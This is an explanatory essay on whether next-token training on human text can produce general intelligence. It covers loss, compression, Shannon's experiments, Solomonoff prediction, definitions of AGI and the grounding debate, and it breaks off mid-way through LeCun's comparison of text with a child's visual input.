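# Can Next-Token Training on Human Text Produce General Intelligence, and Why Is Reliability Hard to Perfect?

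## What is next-token training, and what is claimed for it?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. It is a neural network, so its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers of these models all begin by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the network predicts well what comes next in a very large body of existing writing. This stage is usually called pretraining, though "next-token training" describes it better.

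Some researchers argue that a system would need general intelligence to predict human writing very well, because what people write depends on what they know and how they reason. Others think that prediction alone produces systems that get most things right but still fail too often to be left unsupervised. They think making these systems reliable requires other kinds of training, tools, or a different way of learning altogether.

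### Tokens, the training loop and loss

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can read and write only the tokens in its vocabulary, a fixed list whose length its developers choose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. Because its vocabulary is smaller, the smallest model needs more tokens for the same text.

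The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes the training loop as a few lines of pseudocode. At each position in a text, the loop changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable given the tokens before it, then moves forward one position and repeats. A passage of 8,192 tokens, the length used in pretraining K2-Horizon, provides 8,191 predictions to train on, and nobody has to label them because the text contains the correct answers. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

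Loss is the score that training pushes down. It is the average "surprise" at the token that really came next, where surprise is a technical term for the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token:

surprise = −log₂(p) bits

Suppose the model gave one token in a passage a probability of 1/8, which is 3 bits of surprise, and the next a probability of 1/2, which is 1 bit. The loss is the average, 2 bits per token, or about 1.39 nats (the same quantity with natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Because surprise is logarithmic, it can be added across tokens. The model gave the pair a joint probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits. Logarithms also make confident mistakes add much more to the loss, since a true token with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits of surprise. A network that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over K2-Horizon's larger vocabulary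 would have a loss of just under 18 bits per token.

No predictor can reach a loss of zero, because some text is unpredictable. After "I tossed a coin and it came up", the best any predictor can do is split the probability between heads and tails, which gives a loss of about 1 bit. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss. In the arguments below, a "perfect predictor" therefore means one that gives every possible continuation its true probability, not one that always guesses the next token correctly.

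### Sampling

Software turns probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to its probability, appending it, and running the network again on the longer text. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.97 and the sampling follows the probabilities exactly, about 3 runs in 100 will contain something else at that point. The same question can therefore get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another. When generating text, the network also reads its own earlier tokens, including wrong ones, whereas in pretraining the preceding tokens always came from an existing document.

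### Base models and deployed systems

A base model is one that has had only next-token training, so it continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because in documents such as exam papers one question often follows another.

The systems people use in 2026 have also had post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Its common stages are supervised fine-tuning (more practice on chosen example answers), preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers differ in how many stages they use and in what order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement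 learning came before preference tuning, and a separate alignment stage came last. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned the result.

Post-training is short compared with base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training for its 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days of post-training. These training times don't show how much of the finished model's ability came from each stage, though people on both sides of the argument sometimes write as if they did.

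The phrase "just a next-token predictor" conflates at least three things: how the system emits text, what its training rewarded, and what goes on inside it. It is plainly true of a deployed system only in the first sense. McGoldrick compares this with chess. A program trained on grandmasters' games to guess the grandmaster's next move is a next-move predictor. An engine that has explored games of its own and picks the move most likely to win also produces one move at a time, but "predictor" is an odd word for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that a training objective describes the process that shaped a network but leaves open what computation that process produced. A LessWrong post, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, objects to people who go straight from the label to a list of things that models cannot do. That objection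 seems right, but the label also doesn't justify concluding that a model that learned to predict everything must understand everything.

### Three claims under one name

"Next-token training can produce general intelligence" is ambiguous between three claims, and they need different evidence.

The ideal-predictor claim is that a perfect predictor of human text would be generally intelligent. Because the claim is about an ideal case, it could be true even if no one can build such a predictor, and the failures of existing models don't refute it.

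The trainability claim is that an actual network, with the text and computing power that exist or soon will, would reach general intelligence through next-token training. Whether this is true depends heavily on which predictions account for the last bit of loss above the irreducible minimum. Most tokens in a proof or a program are routine, and a few carry the idea. A network could miss many of those few and still have an average loss very close to the best possible, so a claim that holds for perfect prediction need not hold for nearly perfect prediction.

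The best-route claim is that next-token training reaches general intelligence with fewer resources or a better chance of success than the alternatives. Even complete success would not establish this, because the claim also depends on how well the alternatives would do.

One can consistently accept the ideal-predictor claim and reject the other two, by holding that a perfect predictor would be intelligent but that gradually adjusting weights on a finite amount of text will never find it, or will need an absurd amount of resources to do so. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, expressed something close to this view in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He also thought it quite likely that the existing paradigm was "not quite going to be the AGI form factor" (AGI is artificial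 general intelligence), though he expected it to go very far. The second remark does not retract the first, which was about what good prediction involves and was not a promise about GPT models.

Someone could also accept trainability and reject the best-route claim. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from less reading. Bach also denies that today's systems are general at all, but his objection to how much text they need would apply even if they were.

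### What "by itself" leaves out

The trainability claim usually carries the words "by itself", and these exclude post-training. Beyond that the boundary is disputed.

Prompting is the mildest intervention. A user puts instructions or a few worked examples before the question without changing the model's weights, so any ability that appears must already have been in the base model. One objection is that a person who tries thirty prompts and keeps the best one has also contributed to the result.

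Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, is harder to attribute to next-token training alone. The model still produces it by ordinary sampling, and human text contains many worked solutions to imitate. Sutskever told Patel that the models of the time were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to do it mentally, but quite good when allowed to think out loud. But current systems reason at length in large part because of post-training aimed at it. Ettinger and colleagues trained their Olmo 3 Think model to do so by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and saw gains at each stage. Olmo 3 Think's worked solutions are therefore at most partial evidence of what next-token training can achieve by itself, unlike those of a base model.

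When a system uses tools such as a calculator or a search engine, the model's weights again stay fixed, but the correct digits come from the calculator. The setup around a model can greatly affect its score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its own reasoning from move to move. Neither score measures prediction alone, because Astra is a deployed system built with far more than pretraining. The gap between them is a reason to check what was running besides the model when interpreting any score.

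A sensible convention is to credit abilities to next-token training based on how the model's weights were set. If next-token training alone set them, then anything the model can do with prompting or written-out reasoning counts as a result of that training, while abilities that depend on tools are counted separately.

Even under this convention, a base model's training data can include more than ordinary human text. Both recent open projects include a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. The K2-Horizon team kept the next-token objective in that stage but switched to about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and reasoning traces to their mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. In addition, roughly 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens were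 synthetic, meaning that they came from the developers' data pipelines and not directly from human authors. The resulting models are still base models by the usual definition, but they are weaker evidence about what training on *human* text can produce than older base models trained mostly on web pages and books.

### General intelligence, from loose to demanding

Whether any of the three claims is true depends on what "general intelligence" means, and people use the term inconsistently. Musser notes that AI systems met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but today's systems lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

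Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a loose standard for general intelligence in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They count a system as general if it is competent at tasks it was never explicitly trained for, including tasks it picks up from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They concede that models invent citations and make arithmetic mistakes, but they don't think such flaws disqualify a system, and they say that fixing every flaw would take superintelligence. By this standard, the leading models of 2023 already qualified. Four professors at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar verdict in a comment for *Nature*. According to Johnson's account for the university, they require breadth across domains and depth within them, but not perfection, since no human is perfect.

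*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more precisely, as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is modeled on human psychometric tests and covers ten abilities worth 10% each, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Under this scheme, an ideal predictor that handled only text could still lose most or all of the 20 points for visual and auditory processing. It would probably lose another 10 for memory storage, because its weights stop changing when training ends. One could fairly object that deafness and blindness do not make a person less intelligent, but that is an objection to the definition of AGI rather than a claim about what the predictor can do.

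The most demanding of the three definitions is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published in June 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do the work of every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. (A footnote on the same page instead describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and estimated that, if they do, it will be in 2050.

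So the first claimed successes under the loose standard came in 2023, while the median date for the demanding one is 2050. Much of the apparent disagreement about next-token training comes from these different standards. The cost condition also makes the ideal-predictor claim hard to state, because a hypothetical perfect predictor has no price. And all the systems with claimed successes from ChatGPT onward had post-training, so calling them "AGI" would not by itself settle what next-token training contributed.

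### Reliability and nines

Reliability is the probability that a system gets a given kind of task right on each try. A system that is 90% reliable fails about 100 times in a thousand tries, one that is 99% reliable fails about 10 times, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails about once. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a nine. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, but both cut the failure rate by the same factor.

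A benchmark score only partly measures reliability, because it doesn't show how failures are distributed. A system that scores 90% on a test may solve each problem nine times in ten, or it may always solve the same 90% of the problems and always fail the rest. Users can learn not to give a system the problems it always fails, but if it sometimes fails on every problem, they have to check every answer.

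The definitions above treat reliability very differently. The San Diego professors deny that general intelligence requires it and object to industry leaders who demand it. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard implicitly requires much of it, since a system that got one contract in ten badly wrong would hardly outperform a good lawyer at drafting them. Patel asked Sutskever to suppose that language models had turned out to be an economic disappointment by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely but named reliability as the best explanation, because people would still have to double-check all the answers. He compared the models of 2023 to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as if it can do everything but still has a long way to go.

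## Why might predicting text require intelligence?

The best-known argument for the ideal-predictor claim comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. He argues that people's writing relies on logic, causality, history and much else, so a model cannot predict it as well as possible without learning about all of these. Early in training, a model can lower its loss by learning easy patterns, but once it has learned those, it can improve further only by learning the hard ones.

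### From 8 bits to the last fraction of one

Gwern measures loss in bits per character instead of bits per token. A character stored as one byte has 256 possible values, so a model that gives each value the same probability has a loss of log₂(256) = 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to around 5 bits. Learning which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work, lowers it to 3 or 4, though text sampled from the model is still gibberish.

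The model next learns associations between words. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" may appear soon, so the model can put some probability on "W" and, if the W appears, nearly all of it on "ashington". This lowers the loss to a little below 3 bits. Learning some grammar and word order lowers it to about 2 bits, and sentences start to make sense, although the model may still make factual errors such as "Washington was President after Jefferson". Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, samples sound human for a few sentences before a living character is described as dead or an argument drifts off topic.

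Gwern based these figures on watching small networks train, and he offers them only as illustrations. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had calculated the first part of the same descent almost seventy years earlier. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) gives the uncertainty of the next character for a predictor that uses only simple statistics, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), the notes for a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, reprints text that Shannon generated from such statistics in 1948.

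| Statistics the predictor uses | Bits per character | Start of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 27 symbols equally likely) | 4.76 | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequency of each symbol | 4.03 | OCRO HLI RGWR |
| Frequency of each pair | 3.32 | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Frequency of each triple | 3.1 | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |

Shannon lowered his estimate to 2.14 bits by using the frequencies of whole words. Counting longer sequences soon stops helping, because many reasonable phrases have never appeared anywhere. Williamson reports that Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna" online. To give such phrases sensible probabilities, a predictor has to generalize from other phrases.

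### Why the last bits might be the deepest

Gwern estimates that people predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and that the loss of the models of the time was more than 0.4 bits higher. He thinks all the models' mistakes contribute to this gap, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, losing track of who is alive, or failing to follow a dozen dinner guests who are scheming against each other. Correcting any one of these mistakes improves prediction slightly, in a few texts, which is why he says that "the last bits are deepest".

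His clearest example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose one model picks between "he" and "she" at random and another always gets it right. The first model's loss is 1 bit higher at the pronoun and the same everywhere else. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference in average loss is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but this difference is less than 1% of the total for a model with a loss of 2 bits per character. Most mistakes are also much rarer than one per sentence. If a model has to guess like this once every 10,000 characters, which is a few pages, its loss rises by 0.0001 bits per character.

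So the errors people care about barely affect the average loss. This supports Gwern's view that a small remaining loss can matter a great deal. It also suggests that training may be slow to remove these errors, since training works by lowering the loss and fixing them lowers it very little. The problem gets worse as the model improves. Raising the probability of "she" from 50% to 90% cuts the loss on that word by about 0.85 bits. Going from 90% to 99% cuts it by another 0.14 bits, and going from 99% to 99.9% by only 0.013. For a user, each of the last two steps cuts failures tenfold, but the final step lowers the loss by only about a tenth as much as the one before it.

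Some historical evidence supports the slogan. Gwern quotes a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues, which compares Shannon's human subjects with a 1996 program that predicted characters from counts of earlier sequences. The program reached 1.46 bits per character, and Collobert and colleagues put the gap between people and such programs at 0.2 bits. The comparison is rough because the people and the program were tested on different texts. If it is even approximately right, a person's whole knowledge of the world improved prediction by only a fraction of a bit per character over a program that had none.

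The slogan is too strong, though. It seems safer to say only that the bits requiring intelligence are among the last to go. Much of the loss that remains late in training comes from shallow details, such as the digits of a phone number or the surname of a minor official. Some of this is unpredictable, and a bigger model can reduce the rest by memorizing more, so we can't tell from a fall in loss alone which kind of error went away. Gwern reports that the final fractions of loss seem to make a substantial difference to sample quality, but this is an informal observation.

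### Prediction as compression

Data compression offers one reason to expect better prediction to involve understanding, and not just a larger store of memorized text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that a good predictor can always serve as a good compressor, and vice versa.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the actual next token, divides it in the same way, and continues to the end of the text, then transmits a number inside the final piece. If a message has two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2, the final piece is 1/16 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits. The receiver divides the interval in the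 same way and recovers each token by checking which piece contains the number.

Those 4 bits are also the total surprise of the message. With exact arithmetic, the code for a text of any length is less than 2 bits longer than the text's total surprise. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that the quality of the model's predictions determines the compression almost entirely. A loss of 1 bit per character therefore means the model could compress ordinary text, stored at 8 bits per character, to an eighth of its size.

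A compressor can also be turned into a predictor by giving a high probability to any continuation that adds few bits to the compressed file. Even gzip, a standard program for shrinking files, is a language model in this sense, though a very poor one. Nobody thinks gzip understands text, so the equivalence between compression and prediction can't by itself show that prediction requires understanding.

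Understanding helps with compression because a rule is often much shorter than a list of its instances. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the procedure for adding takes a few lines. Gwern argues that something similar happens inside networks. Memorized answers are the easiest to learn, so they do well early in training. But a network can't memorize every sum that occurs in a large part of the internet, and eventually the simplest way to predict them is to do the arithmetic. He presents this explanation as likely but not established.

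Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on text, could also compress images and speech. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Evidently some of what the model had learned was not specific to words.

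These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs to decompress the text. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When they counted the model's weights as part of the compressed file, the result was about 14 times as large as the original. The weights would add proportionally less to a much longer text, such as a whole pretraining corpus. Still, low loss on a modest amount of text is weak evidence that a network has found short rules, because its weights can also hold an enormous amount of memorized detail.

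### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon tested how predictable English is by asking people to guess text letter by letter. In one version, the subject guessed an unfamiliar text, and Shannon supplied the right letter after each mistake. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right. Out of 102 characters, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five guesses.

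Shannon pointed out that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. If the subject had an identical twin who always guessed in the same way, the twin could use the numbers to recover the text. The twin plays the same role as the receiver's copy of the model in arithmetic coding. Since most of the numbers are 1, the list compresses very well.

When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, their first guess at the next letter was right 80 times in 100. From results like these, Shannon estimated that English contains about 1 bit per letter, and the usually quoted range is 0.6 to 1.3. The upper end is roughly how many bits per letter it would take to encode the number of guesses the subject needed, and the lower end is the lowest unpredictability of English consistent with those guesses. Gwern's figure of 0.7 for human performance is near the lower end, so it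 implies better prediction than Shannon's subjects demonstrated.

The game also differs from what language models do. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Shannon's subjects only had to guess letters in order, from most to least likely, whereas language modeling requires estimating each probability. Someone could rank the letters perfectly and still have little idea whether the top one has a 60% or a 95% chance, and a model's loss depends on those probabilities.

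Researchers can now use language models in place of Shannon's human subjects. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.56 nats per token. That is about 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, which is close to Shannon's estimate. This figure is an upper limit on the text's unpredictability, because an imperfect predictor always has a higher average loss than a perfect one.

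*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Given about 100 characters of context, all four were already within the bounds Shannon estimated from human predictions. On ordinary web text, their loss kept falling as the context grew to around 10,000 characters, and it showed no sign of leveling off. On poems, it did seem to level off. So Shannon's bounds don't limit how low a model's loss can go, and nobody knows exactly what the irreducible loss of English is.

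Scheibner and colleagues also followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. This fits Gwern's account, in which the late stages of training are hard partly because the relevant pieces of text are far apart.

### What Solomonoff's predictor proves

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that is ideal in a precise sense. It averages the predictions of every possible computer program, and each extra bit in a program's length halves that program's weight in the average. Short explanations therefore count for much more than long ones, but no explanation is excluded. If S is Solomonoff's predictor and q is any program that assigns probabilities to text, then over any text:

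total surprise of S ≤ total surprise of q + length of q in bits

The right-hand term stays fixed however long the text is. Suppose a 10-million-bit program gives every continuation of human writing its true probability. Over a trillion tokens, Solomonoff's predictor would have at most 10 million bits more surprise than that program, or 0.00001 bits per token. It would achieve this with no prior information about English or people.

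This result supports the ideal-predictor claim. It means that a general method of prediction can use any regularity in human text, however abstract, that a program could capture, so prediction has no built-in limit.

We can learn very little about actual networks from the guarantee for Solomonoff's method. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, explains why nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Computing the average requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the text seen so far, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running ever will. One can only approach the answer from below. Real training instead adjusts the weights of one network a little at a time, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

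The guarantee also limits only the total excess, not where in the text it falls. In the example above, the allowance of 10 million bits is a negligible part of the whole, but it is enough for a predictor to choose between "he" and "she" by coin toss 10 million times.

### Understanding what produced the text

Sutskever made a less technical argument in his interview with Patel. Patel had suggested that a model trained to predict people could only match them. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that predicting text well means understanding the reality behind it. He conceded that this is statistics, but said that to compress those statistics, a model has to capture what in the world creates them. For human writing, that includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thought a model could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

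Williamson gives a mathematical version, in which he hides one symbol in the middle of a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Any mathematician can see that the missing symbol almost certainly stands for a point. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly 100% sure which point it is, but both are needed. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

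"Necessarily" seems too strong for this example. Hartshorne's book is a standard text, and a network that had seen enough copies could fill the gap from memory. The argument is much stronger for an unpublished proof. Even then, a model could get the crucial symbol wrong and still have a very low loss on the page. Sutskever's argument has the same limitation, since a model can predict most of a text fairly well with only a shallow grasp of what produced it.

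### Gwern's doubts

Gwern was slow to believe the argument. He calls it "logically impeccable" but says it never struck him as convincing and felt too much like a magic trick. Computer scientists already had algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe, and he thought prediction might be another. The subtle patterns could be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists, models might have to be absurdly large, or abstraction might need a different architecture. He also worried that a model might keep absorbing facts and improving at the surface level without ever learning to reason.

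GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. Its loss had continued to fall along the expected curve, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it specifically to do that. This is good evidence that prediction would not stall early, but much weaker evidence about the end of the curve, where the errors he considers deepest are. How many resources each further reduction in loss takes is a separate question. Gwern also admits that he couldn't say which new abilities a given reduction would bring and knew of no one who could.

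### People are poor next-token predictors

Gwern proposes the human-level loss of 0.7 bits per character as a threshold, asking how anyone could say that a model with a lower loss doesn't truly understand. This assumes that people are good at predicting text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*.

In their first experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when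 the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to make a single best guess, so the second experiment tried to measure people's probabilities. Each of 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by a small model, and chose a probability between 1% and 99% that the first was the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the loss of human predictors, which was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. This result is less reliable because the scoring confused some players, the method heavily penalizes anyone who is bad at stating probabilities, and the comparisons covered only 120 points in the text. The first experiment doesn't have these problems, and it also found that people predict worse than models.

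These findings also undermine a calculation in Gwern's essay. He guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a human, partly because of a published human perplexity of 12. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, or roughly the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict.) Shlegeris and colleagues traced that figure to a study in which people only rated how human some sentences sounded. Its researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond the data. Gwern had flagged the figure as "highly extrapolated" but found nothing better to use.

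People write better than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to give sensible probabilities to all of them, and some of those probabilities depend on very broad knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and adds that a model that outpredicts people may still be bad at planning.

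Average loss therefore doesn't work as a threshold for human-level ability. A model can have a lower average loss than a person by doing better on thousands of names, formats and turns of phrase, and still do worse on the few tokens that require reasoning. Results from Delétang and colleagues support this. When Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, its loss was about 0.71 bits per character, almost exactly Gwern's human level, yet its general ability was far below a person's. The comparison with Shannon's subjects isn't fair, because the file contains a lot of predictable markup and the model had probably seen many of the articles in training.

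Gwern's essay also sets a stricter condition, that the model must predict the next character as well as a person could "for every string". The experiments don't undermine this condition, because a model can't meet it by making up for bad reasoning with a good memory for names. A model that met it would do at least as well as a person at predicting the last line of a new proof, or what a suspicious dinner guest says next. Average loss can't show whether a model meets this condition, so checking would require tests on the particular tokens where a person has to think.

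## Does human text contain enough to learn from?

The arguments for the ideal-predictor claim assume that writing reflects the world closely enough for a predictor to learn about the world from it. This could fail in three ways. The information might not be in the text. It might be there but take more computing power to extract than any real learner has. Or a real learner could extract it, but next-token training might produce a model that predicts almost as well without it. People often treat evidence about one of these as if it settled the others. Solomonoff's guarantee, for example, assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't show what real training will find.

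### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text alone lacks the information needed to learn meaning. They use "form" for the marks and sounds of a language, and define meaning as the relation between forms and the communicative intents people use them to express. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. If the training data contains only form, they argue, a model has nothing from which to learn that relation.

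In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because earlier messages about ropes and nails got similar replies. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it has no idea what the words refer to.

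They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this undermines the example more than the argument, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a modern training corpus includes survival guides and many accounts of bear attacks. The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut if someone showed it one, and neither can any system that handles only text. But a system doesn't need to recognize coconuts to give an islander advice in words.

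Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. If meaning is a relation to things outside language, a system exposed only to language lacks at least one side of that relation. But Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's messages will eventually diverge from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. That prediction is about output, so it doesn't depend on how anyone defines meaning.

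### When form provably isn't enough

Bender and Koller give a second example that is easier to analyze. They ask whether a model could learn what programs do if it trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never saw a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. One reply is that the code includes tests. If "x = 3" often comes before "assert x == 3", a learner can work out what assignment does, because programmers usually write assertions that they expect to pass.

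Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how far such clues can go. They imagined a learner that gets more help than any corpus could give. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. If every expression in a language has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner needs only a finite number of these questions to represent each expression's meaning correctly.

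Learning meaning from text can be impossible if the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small Python-like languages that are identical except for a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The programs check whether a number n is less than M, and the learner must work out whether this check is true for every n. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to a million, and the check was true each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. Trying larger numbers doesn't settle the question, because M could still be finite and larger than every number tried.

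The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be right about every n. If no program contains a number above a million, the learner can find M, or establish that it is out of range, with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. The theorem shows that assertions are not always enough to recover exact meaning, but it leaves open whether ordinary text is enough to recover most of it.

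### When a perfect predictor's probabilities contain meaning

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a result in the other direction. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. They start with a very simple kind of speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences they believe. If this speaker has just said "John has at least two cats", they are exactly as likely to continue with "John has a cat" as to repeat themselves, because anyone who believes the first sentence also believes the second. It doesn't work the other way around. A speaker who says "John has a cat" may think he has only one, so "John has at least two cats" is less likely than a repetition. If p(xy) is the probability of x followed by y, then:

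x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues prove a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief:

x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

Here "end" means that the text stops. Roughly, the equation holds if saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. A perfect model of such speakers' writing would therefore contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which, even if it had been trained only on text.

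This information is hard to extract. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as much text as GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about 10^17, or 10 million times as much. A language model can generalize instead of counting, but they doubted that ordinary training would make its probabilities accurate enough. The test depends on p(yy), the probability of saying sentence y twice in a row, and people do this so rarely that getting p(yy) wrong hardly affects the loss. In a toy language with seven utterances, however, a simple model that generalized from short sequences separated entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did.

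Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tested the equation on real models and natural sentences. The equation detected entailment well above chance, but mostly with the sign reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely as continuations, not less likely as the theory predicted. People repeat themselves more than the theory allows. It predicts that at most about 1 sentence in 20,000 follows logically from what came just before, but Merrill and colleagues found at least 1 in 420 on Wikipedia and 1 in 53 in a collection of news articles. On the broad test sets, models with lower loss generally did better, and one base model, Pythia-12B, improved during pretraining.

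So prediction picks up some information about meaning from ordinary text, although the 2022 proof relied on an unrealistic model of speakers. But entailment is a relation between sentences, so someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can accept all of this and still say that the model has no connection between sentences and the world.

### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different objection. He thinks there is too little information in text, and he compares it with how much a young child sees. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out one version of his arithmetic, which comes to:

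- Text: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes per token = 2 × 10^13 bytes
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibers × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

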